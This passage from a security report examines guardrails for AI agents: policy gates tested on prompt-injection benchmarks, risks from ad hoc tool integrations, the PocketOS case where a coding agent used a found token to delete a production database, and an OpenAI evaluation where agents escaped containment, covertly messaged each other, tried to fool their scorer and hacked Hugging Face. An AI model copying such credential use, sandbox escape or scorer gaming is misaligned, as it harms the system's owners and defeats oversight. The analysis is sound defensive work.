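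PACE also checks whether the user's request authorises the effect. It derives this authority only from the user's instruction channel, so text on a web page can't extend it.

In the example, PACE could detect a figure that the agent copied exactly from the report, if the operator had registered it as protected. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the matching misses paraphrase, translation and text split into fragments, and a summary is mostly paraphrase. Wu and Gong's own monitor, Sentinel, treats every document read during the session as a possible source of anything the agent sends later. That catches the summary, but it would also block an unrelated message to the partner, such as one about lunch.

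Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection against agents doing banking, travel, Slack or office tasks. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, PACE reduced the success rate in the worst group of attacks from 100% to 8.1%. In a smaller test with another model, an attacker able to adapt to the defence succeeded against 21 of 30 targets without PACE and none with it. With so few targets, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

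PACE's full mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to these results. The proof covers a strict version that always keeps the cut, but all the experiments used a version in which the authority check can restore a call that the path check has blocked. A restored call has the user's authority but may still carry data along the path that PACE was designed to cut.

The strict version might be difficult to use. On AgentDyn, another of the benchmarks, the path check proposed an intervention in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%). When Li and colleagues ran it alone on a subset of AgentDyn tasks, the completion rate fell from 66.7% to zero. They attribute most of PACE's protection to the authority check, so tracking data seems to have contributed less than the design's emphasis on it suggests.

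### The conditions for a guarantee

A gate can guarantee that a harm won't happen only if every route to the harm passes through it, its policy covers the harm, the arguments it checks describe the action's real effect, and it blocks any action it can't evaluate. Existing gates fall short on each of these conditions.

Uchibeke argues that nobody can bypass the gate, but this assumes that the program running the agent always consults it, as a reference monitor requires. Even then, the gate may check only the start of an action, such as a call to run a script. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's warning that an application loses visibility once control passes to another process. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) combined limits on an agent's tools with an operating-system sandbox whose restrictions also bind every process the agent starts. The two controls overlap,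 so the sandbox can still stop an action that the tool limits miss.

A gate that receives every call can still have an incomplete policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. In AgentDojo's banking tests, the rules allowed payments to anyone the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 runs, but in 8 of them planted instructions led the agent to pay somebody already in the history. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and involved $41,250 of simulated money. In one task, the user had only asked a question, but the agent made four payments of $10,000. The benchmark's attack success rate was still zero because the money didn't go to the attacker.

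Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. But these figures count only violations of the parts of the policy encoded for the test, and NOMOS drew rules from six of the policy's eight sections.

A call's arguments may not show its effect. In another of Wu and Gong's cases, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a "Team Reference Sheet" with pay guidance restricted to managers and human resources, but neither the file's name nor the request indicates the restriction. Wu and Gong gave five models 60 risky requests of this general kind, and each model carried out a violation in 54 to 59 of them.

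A filter that examined only content classified 68.8% of the recorded runs correctly. Sentinel, which could look up the status of each document and contact, reached 93.0%. Wu and Gong created those status records for the test, and a real company's records are likely to be less complete. If nobody has recorded that the sheet is restricted, the gate has no basis for blocking it.

A gate also needs a safe response to its own failures. Uchibeke's gate refuses the call if the authorisation service is unavailable, unless an operator has chosen otherwise. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) let the call go ahead if they crash, so that a programming error can't block legitimate work. However, an attacker who finds an input that crashes the gate can then get a forbidden call through.

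The wording of a rule can have the same effect. Suppose one rule blocks a refund if the account has a fraud warning, and another allows it only if staff have verified the account. If the account's record is missing, the first rule lets the refund through and the second blocks it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the second form for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

### Blocking an action and completing the task

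A gate can block a harmful action but leave the user's problem unsolved. Dantas and colleagues therefore distinguish the safety of single actions from the safety of a whole task. They measure task-level safety by the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. An agent that refuses everything takes no unsafe actions but has a safe success rate of zero.

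Their main evidence, including the figure that 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with simulated airline and retail customers and two small open-weight models. A verifier reviewed each proposed action and sent unacceptable ones back for revision. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about gates with fixed rules.

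| Model and domain | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed safely with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The exact figure, 94.1%, is for GPT-OSS-20B in retail and is the highest that Sah and colleagues report. The safe success rate there was only 0.6% with the verifier, but it was zero without it. These agents almost never completed a task safely even without the verifier, so the experiment gives no reason to think that blocking caused agents that had worked safely to fail.

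The verifier also missed many violations. An audit of the GPT-OSS-20B retail runs found violations in nearly all the completed tasks, even when the verifier was running. The audit probably counted violations that the verifier didn't recognise, mainly invented customer details. In one run without the verifier, a customer was reluctant to identify himself, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

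Dantas and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate to agents finding other unsafe routes. Sah and colleagues put more weight on failure to recover. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled. An agent could also get past the verifier by persisting, because the program accepted its last proposal after three rejections in a row, though this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. The design with planning and review used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the plain agent. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as "Very Low".

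Reddy and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with fixed rules. They added four small gates to τ²-bench's airline tasks, including one that checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repetition found almost the same gain. In 78% of the failures they had observed, the database ended up wrong though no tool had reported an error. A gate could stop a forbidden change, leaving the booking intact and giving the agent another chance to do what the policy allowed. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody had repeated that test.

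The gates added little in the retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden changes. A correct refusal also does not ensure success, because the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the job.

### Fixed rules compared with a model as reviewer

Fixed rules work well when the relevant facts are available in a definite form, such as an amount, a recipient or the status of a booking. A model, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can also check whether an action fits a vaguely worded request, but its results are less predictable.

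Yu and colleagues tested both kinds of reviewer on the same airline tasks. The agent completed 47.6% of the tasks with fixed rules and 47.2% with a model-based verifier. A rule decision took about three millionths of a second. The verifier had to call a model for every proposed change to the data, and the average run took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. The verifier's results also depended heavily on which model did the reviewing. The agent completed 38% of tasks in all five attempts with the original verifier, 16% with one that ran locally, and 32% with the rules.

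A slower guard can be better for users if it lets the agent complete more of their tasks. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares a guard based on an editable tree of policies with a language model that judges each action. Neither allowed a policy violation that the test could detect. The language model took 4.80 seconds of review per ordinary task and the policy tree took 1.33, but the agent completed 57 of 64 ordinary tasks with the language model and 51 with the policy tree.

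*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, warns that rules can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, one gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, while another was right only 5% of the time.

Rules written by a language model need particular care. When Yu and colleagues turned off their automatic checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the only two that could authenticate a customer, until the agent had authenticated the customer. A rule for a telephone company passed the automatic checks but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are legitimate. Yu and colleagues discovered this by replaying recorded conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

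Rules and model-based reviewers also differ in upkeep. Someone must revise and retest the rules when a policy or tool changes. *ToolGuardian* recommends testing how much of the policy the rules cover, and using mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors into the rules to check whether the test suite detects them. A model-based reviewer can often work directly from the new policy text, but it needs retesting whenever the model changes.

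An organisation can use both mechanical rules and a model's judgment, as long as it decides which prevails. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a design in which a mechanical rejection always overrides a model's approval. A persuasive message to the model therefore can't lift a spending limit, and the model can still object to a payment that satisfies every rule. But the model can't allow a legitimate action that a bad rule has blocked.

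### Do strict rules make agents useless?

The measured effect on task completion ranges from a gain to a severe loss. The table includes Progent, an earlier gate that has a language model write a new policy for each request. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on the same banking tasks as NOMOS. The models and tasks differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Gate | Tasks | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
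|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | τ²-bench airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| PACE, gpt-5.6-luna | AgentDojo | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking, no attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Progent | AgentDojo banking, no attack | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| PACE, Qwen-3.8-27B | Subset of AgentDyn | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Neither change for NOMOS is statistically significant, although its airline gain is significant when a task counts only if the agent completes it in all of two, three or four attempts. PACE lost less than three percentage points on the full AgentDyn benchmark, so the size of its loss depends greatly on which tasks are selected.

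The largest losses for NOMOS occur when an agent has to act on something it discovers while working. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill, and the recipient's account number appears only in the bill file, where an attacker could put a different number. The rule that refuses unfamiliar recipients blocks both the attacker's payment and the real one, because the gate can't distinguish the biller's account number from the attacker's. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, broadening one such rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

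The objection is therefore justified for some kinds of work. When the gate lacks a fact it needs, a more accurate rule isn't always possible, but the user may know that fact. The gate could show the user the unfamiliar account number and ask for confirmation instead of refusing the bill. Confirmation would interrupt the user only for new recipients. Uchibeke's specification provides for this escalation, but the company's own implementation did not include it as of March 2026.

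## What happens to protections when a tool is connected temporarily or ad hoc?

A policy gate can check only the tools that somebody has connected to it and written rules for. An ad hoc integration is a tool, script, credential or exception that someone adds outside the normal review to meet an immediate need, such as when an auditor wants a file by the evening or a colleague wants to try something out. Afterwards, every protection may still be running with its original settings, while the agent can do things that nobody set those protections up to control.

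### An invented example: the one-day export script

In this invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-support agent with twelve reviewed tools for tasks such as looking up orders, reading customers' messages, issuing small refunds and sending replies. All twelve sit behind a gateway, a server that passes every call through a policy gate. The agent's program runs in a container, and a network filter blocks every outside site except the model provider's.

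An auditor asks the support team for last quarter's orders and says more questions will follow. The order tool returns only one order at a time, so an engineer writes a script, export_table, that copies a database table into a file and uploads it to the file-sharing site the auditor uses. The agent will run the script whenever the auditor makes a request, and the engineer plans to remove it the next day.

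Adding the script to the gateway would require written rules and a review. Instead, the engineer takes a minute to add it to the agent program's settings file, and the program now runs the script directly. The gate receives none of these calls, but it still handles calls to the other twelve tools correctly, so a report of its decisions would look normal.

The script also needs access to the database. The database team could issue a read-only token in two days, but the engineer instead uses a personal token that can read and change every table. Many integrations get their authority without anyone deciding to grant it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that a local MCP server runs under the user's own identity and inherits the user's files and environment settings. Goel calls such inherited access ambient authority. In one of Goel's test scenarios, the agent accessed secrets in the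 environment in all ten runs.

Sometimes a narrow credential isn't available. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that OAuth, a standard way to grant an application limited access without giving it a password, can supply short-term credentials. But many services don't support OAuth, so their MCP tools need long-term keys, which often come from a configuration file on the user's machine.

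Suppose an engineer writes an always-allow rule for a script, export_table, so that approval prompts don't interrupt the agent each time it runs the script. The rule identifies the tool only by name, so if a colleague rewrites the script next week to include customers' addresses, the rule will approve the new version too. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani et al., 2026) points out that MCP doesn't require programs to verify which executable component a tool's identity belongs to. When several servers are connected, a call may therefore run the wrong provider's tool. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo et al., 2026) reports that in seven agent frameworks, permissions a user has granted to a tool can persist after its code changes.

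None of the engineer's changes has an end date, and credentials can keep working for years even after they leak. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that over 64% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 million websites, found 1,748 exposed credentials and concluded that such credentials often stay exposed for months or years. The owner of a token that has never leaked has even less reason to look for it.

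A reviewer who examined the script alone might approve it, since exporting a table is a reasonable task. The risk comes from combining the script with the agent's other tools. Before Tuesday, the agent could read messages from strangers but send data out only in replies to individual customers. Now hidden instructions in one customer's message could lead it to export the whole customer table.

Adding a thirteenth tool creates 12 new pairs of tools and 66 new groups of three, so nobody will review every combination. A more practical check is whether the new tool adds a source of private data, a way to send data out or a way to change something. A gate that tracks data provenance could catch some dangerous sequences, but only if the script's calls reached it.

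On that Tuesday, the retailer's protections apply to the script as follows.

| Provision | Does it apply to the export script? |
|---|---|
| Policy gate | No, because the program runs the script without going through the gateway |
| Approval prompt | No, because the always-allow rule answers it |
| Container | Yes, but it protects only the machine that the agent runs on, and the database is elsewhere |
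| Network filter | Partly. It still blocks other sites but permits every account on the file-sharing site, not just the auditor's |
| Database permissions | Yes, but they are the engineer's permissions, which forbid very little |
| Text filter on replies | No, because the data leaves in a file |
| Logs | Partly. The agent's log shows that the script ran, while the database log attributes its queries to the engineer |

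The auditor finishes on Wednesday, and the engineer moves on to something else. A month later, four things remain:

- the personal token, still valid and still in the settings file
- the file-sharing site's entry on the network allowlist
- the always-allow rule for anything called export_table
- the script, which the program still offers to the model as a tool

The agent may use the script again even when no attacker is involved. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten frontier models in three domains and found that the models routinely chose skills and tools with more privilege than the task required. If a manager asks for a summary of last week's orders, the agent might export the full table because that is quicker than looking up each order.

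Deleting the script would not remove the other leftovers. The token would still give full access to the database, and the rule would approve the next tool with the same name.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a credential created for a minor task gave a coding agent the power to delete the database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April.

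A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. According to Crane, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume.

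Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that neither he nor his colleagues knew it could also delete volumes, and that Railway gave no warning when he created it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms that the token had access to everything in the account.

The two accounts disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that customers could limit a project token to one environment. But he concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed. The narrower tokens he describes are limited by where they work, and he doesn't mention one that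 permits only domain changes. A token limited to staging should have protected the production database, but one for managing production domains might not have.

Nobody had connected Railway to the agent as a tool, but the agent could read files and send web requests from a command line. With the token, those two ordinary abilities were enough to delete a database. Someone who reviewed only the agent's list of tools would have missed this.

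Crane believed several safeguards were in place. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, so it didn't literally cover storage volumes. Neither account says whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. PocketOS also had Railway's volume backups, but according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deleted its backups.

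Railway also had mistaken expectations. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had evals (tests of how AI systems behave) for this. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own assistant, which also holds destructive operations for the user's review. PocketOS's agent went directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a deletion through the API was immediate. Complete mediation is supposed to prevent an action from having a safeguard on one route and none on another.

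More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the most recent backup he could recover was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Abdelwahab says Railway later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery. Railway kept separate offsite backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. PocketOS was better protected than Crane thought, but nobody could tell the rental companies that weekend, so it didn't help them.

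Railway announced on 1 May, in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), that deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours. This would have prevented most of the harm to PocketOS, but it doesn't stop someone with a broad token from copying data. Abdelwahab advises customers to connect agents through Railway's MCP server, where the user chooses which projects the agent can reach and receives a short-lived token that is never stored on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or find an old token and bypass the MCP server, so his claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" goes too far.

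Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was promoting Railway's products, so each had reasons to emphasise the other side's mistakes. But they agree on what the token could do and on the lack of an undo option.

### How common are these weaknesses?

Researchers have measured some of these gaps in MCP servers and in agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines for internet-connected systems to find live servers and checked how each one authenticated its callers. Padilla, an independent researcher, scanned for servers four times in July 2026 and tested 414 of them more closely. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published by the security company Astrix,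 examined how open-source servers handle the credentials they need. *SkillScope* (2026) presents a system that looks for skills whose actions exceed what the user's task requires.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote MCP servers | 40.6% had no authentication, 29.0% used a fixed token or key, and 30.5% used OAuth |
| Padilla, one scan | 464 live MCP servers | 106 (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential |
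| Padilla, closer tests | 414 live MCP servers | 91.8% had no OAuth |
| Skverer | Over 5,200 open-source MCP servers | 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived secrets and 8.5% used OAuth |
| *SkillScope* | 68,312 agent skills | 6,590 (9.6%) had excessive privilege |

Padilla sometimes calls the 91.8% of servers without OAuth unauthenticated, but they may still require a key. The 23% and Zhou and colleagues' 40.6% are better estimates of missing authentication. These two figures differ partly because the researchers found their servers in different ways, and neither sample represents all MCP servers. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to offer shell commands without authentication, based on names and descriptions, which don't prove what a tool does.

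Many servers without authentication may do little harm. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of them and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected to it access more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use and left out authentication by mistake.

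Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth for authentication and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, these were the ones that supported automatic registration and that the researchers could test from start to finish, so the result may not hold for the rest.

Padilla's scans also suggest that many servers are temporary. Of the 464 servers found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to previews, test runs and developers' laptops going offline, and infers that people deploy servers without a security review, though the disappearances alone don't show that. Some of the missing servers may still have been online. The number detected had more than tripled in the previous three days while the number of candidates rose by only 13%, which suggests that detection varied from scan to scan.

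The servers that Padilla rated critical were less likely to disappear than the others. Only 9 of the 41 critical servers (22%) were missing on 24 July, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). The difference could shrink in a larger study because there were so few critical servers, but it gives no reason to expect that risky temporary tools will soon disappear on their own.

For skills, the 9.6% depends on SkillScope's own automated judgement of what a task requires. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) gives clearer examples of excess. It identified 94 skills that requested far more access than their stated purpose needed. Its example is a skill for fixing code formatting that asks to read and write every file, contact any website and run shell commands. Another 52 skills accessed stored credentials, which isn't always improper, since a skill that works with a Google account needs some way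 to log in.

These studies counted things that people had published or exposed to the internet. The retailer's script would not appear in any of them, so nobody knows how many similar integrations exist inside companies.

### Remedies and their costs

Registration means keeping a list of every tool an agent can use, including each tool's owner, purpose, credential and end date. If the retailer had required this, someone could have searched the list on Thursday for tools past their end date. The list takes work to maintain, though, and an outdated one can be worse than none because people will trust it.

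The agent's program can also refuse any tool that isn't on the list, an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. This would have stopped the export script until somebody registered it, even in an emergency when the person who approves tools was asleep. The refusal also has to cover general-purpose tools, because an agent that can run any shell command can run an unregistered script. PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a single web request.

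An organisation can deal with changes in a tool's code by pinning a version, so that an approval covers one exact copy. The program records a fingerprint of the code and does not run the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches. A pinned tool doesn't receive security fixes until someone approves the update. Pinning also works poorly for a remote server, whose operator can change the code without altering anything on the customer's machine.

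A changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the change is harmful, so a person or another program has to examine the new code before renewing the approval. Most updates are harmless, and frequent requests to approve them could make people as inattentive as other approval prompts do. An organisation could ask for renewed approval only when an update requests new permissions. That would mean fewer requests but would miss a harmful update that uses the permissions the tool already has.

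Narrow, expiring credentials limit the damage even when the other controls fail. For the auditor's first request, the retailer's database team could have issued a token that could read only the orders table and expired at midnight. The script, the allowlist entry and the always-allow rule might have remained, but after midnight none of them would have given anyone access to the database. An expiry date alone gives much less protection. PocketOS's agent needed only nine seconds, so a one-day token with full access would have been just as dangerous on its first day. A token restricted to domain changes would have been safe even without an expiry date.

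Goel notes that such tokens require a system to issue and manage them, and that narrow permissions can complicate the agent's work. A long job may fail halfway through if its token expires. For agents that serve many employees, Goel suggests on-behalf-of tokens, which give the agent no more access than the person who made the request. In the retailer's case, these tokens would have helped only if the engineer's own access had been narrower.

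### Testing a tool before the agent uses it

*ToolGuardian* combines several of these remedies. It vets each tool before an agent may use it, then checks each call against the current task.

Vetting starts with the tool's description, which the tool's maker wrote and may have falsified. ToolGuardian can then record the tool's requests to the operating system, run it with imitation services to observe its effects, and analyse its source code. The researchers tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real tools, which kept their original descriptions and still did their advertised jobs. The table shows how many tools ToolGuardian's logical rules rejected as evidence was added.

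| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Also requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Also effects observed in trial runs | 6 | 0 |
| Also analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions alone were useless because the malicious and harmless versions shared the same descriptions. A company that approves tools by reading their descriptions may therefore gain no security. Trial runs gave the best balance between catching malicious tools and accepting harmless ones, although they reveal only behaviour that the test inputs trigger. Source code analysis caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. One was an administrative tool that needed to run programs and capture the screen to do its job.

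The table understates the burden on users. ToolGuardian can also admit a tool with restrictions, and at every level of evidence the rules either restricted or rejected all eight harmless tools. With trial runs, the two malicious tools that weren't rejected received a restriction or a warning. Both the protection and the burden on users therefore depend almost entirely on what the restrictions prevent, which the vetting test didn't measure.

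In the separate test of calls during a task, ToolGuardian classified all 20 scenarios correctly, including eight that combined several steps. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations. They caution that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, but not that they would cover a real company's tasks. The vetting percentages are based on only 16 tools and could change substantially in a larger test.

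### Does strict review push people towards unregistered tools?

The objection is plausible. The retailer's engineer knew how to request a safe token and avoided it because of the two-day wait. If the company adds another form and a committee, the next engineer will have a stronger reason to edit the settings file quietly, and the register will list only tools whose owners had time to register them. ToolGuardian's results make this worse, because a developer whose harmless tool always comes back with restrictions will learn to expect trouble from registering one.

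Two of the accounts above support the idea that people take the easiest route. Abdelwahab partly blames PocketOS's token on a process in which the easiest choice was the broadest. Padilla argues that many MCP servers lack authentication because the standard way to create one leaves it open, and recommends that developer kits turn authentication on by default. Neither measured how people respond to a stricter review, and the ToolGuardian experiment involved no users who could have bypassed it.

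If convenience is the cause, making the safe route faster should help more than making the review stricter. The retailer could let any engineer register a one-day tool without human review if the tool reads a single named table, sends data to one approved folder and uses a token that expires that night. Tools that change data or need to stay connected longer would still require a review. The retailer would have to build this registration service and watch for engineers who keep renewing the same one-day tool.

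A company can make its own agent refuse unknown tools, but some employees will still get around this by installing a different agent on a laptop and giving it the same database token. The database cannot distinguish between agents using the same token, but it can enforce the token's limits on all of them. A company that can implement only one of these protections should therefore probably start by limiting what its credentials allow.

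## Why did several layers fail together at OpenAI in 2026?

Limiting credentials is one layer of protection. Security engineers usually recommend several layers so that one control stops what another misses, an approach they call defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. That is less likely if the holes are unrelated, but several layers can fail at once because they depend on the same thing, which engineers call common-cause failure.

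In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents behind several layers of protection. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of those agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined what the agents did and why. For that investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, so most of what is publicly known about those safeguards comes from OpenAI.

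### What OpenAI intended

The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents write code to exploit a given software vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Containment therefore depended on the test environment.

Each run had its own container. The agents needed software packages, but OpenAI didn't want the containers to contact public registries directly, so it hosted a copy of JFrog's package service, Artifactory, to fetch packages for the agents.

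| Control | What OpenAI intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of each run | A separate container for every run | Agents in separate containers left messages for each other in the package service |
| Package service | Packages without direct contact with public registries | Agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet and repeatedly gained administrator access to it |
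| Outbound network limits | No direct internet access for these runs | The limits blocked direct connections but not requests that the package service made for an agent |
| Credentials | One shared credential that let many workloads fetch packages | Agents used it to write messages and later to obtain administrator credentials |
| Monitoring | Alerts about suspicious activity | Alerts came on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but none led staff to the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way |
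| Incident response | Staff investigate an alert and contain the problem | Staff let a run continue after the June alert, and evaluations resumed two days after the discovery of 5 July |

The network limits partly worked. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package service. A simple connection test would have exposed the open network in Anthropic's evaluations, but it would not have detected this route, which ran through a permitted service.

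### The warnings before the attack

The first signs came from training tasks that agents had no legitimate way to finish. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the files through the package service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The shared credential already let agents write files, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this.

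By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the team did next. OpenAI could have responded by withdrawing the shared credential, searching the service for other messages and pausing the affected training runs.

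A pause might have changed the models as well as the environment. The research model that led the attack was in training while the message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings and communicating in improvised ways. Each week of delay therefore gave the model more chances to learn the behaviour that the sandbox was supposed to contain.

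On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator credentials. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network for reachable services. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

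This was probably the best opportunity to prevent the attack. Staff had correctly identified what was happening, so d was high in the earlier calculation, but nobody stopped it, so e was zero. Halting the run and inspecting the service might have revealed the administrator accounts that agents had created the previous evening. It would also have stopped the run before 29 June, when agents first ran their own code on the service.

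OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for the advice, but a scan may have looked normal in an evaluation that asks agents to hack things. If so, a more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped, and the responders needed a rule to stop an evaluation when its agents touch anything outside their assigned targets, even if the activity resembles the task.

The agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service late on 4 July, and an alert followed on 5 July. Because the service had stopped working, responders had to restore it, and in doing so they discovered that agents had held administrator control of it for over a week.

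OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt copy online on 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the paths that agents had exploited, restricted the requests they could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. These measures closed the route that staff had found, but every run still connected to the same service.

OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response at that time. But responders had identified the message board on 27 June, so their findings had apparently not reached those leaders. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The discovery on 5 July could have triggered a longer suspension, lasting until each run had its own package service or until somebody had checked whether one run could leave a message for another.

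### From the restart to containment

METR reports that OpenAI's researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents after the restart and that many ran for days. According to OpenAI's event log, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt service at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. That was less than two days after the service came online and about three hours after the earliest run in METR's records began.

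Later that day, agents created a new message board by writing messages into the names of folders. METR explains that this required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so removing the shared credential couldn't have prevented it. About 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. Nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

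Impossible tasks again played a large part. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with no legitimate solution looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and some came to believe that Hugging Face held useful information. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, but METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as out of scope.

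The agents found passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with such evaluations.

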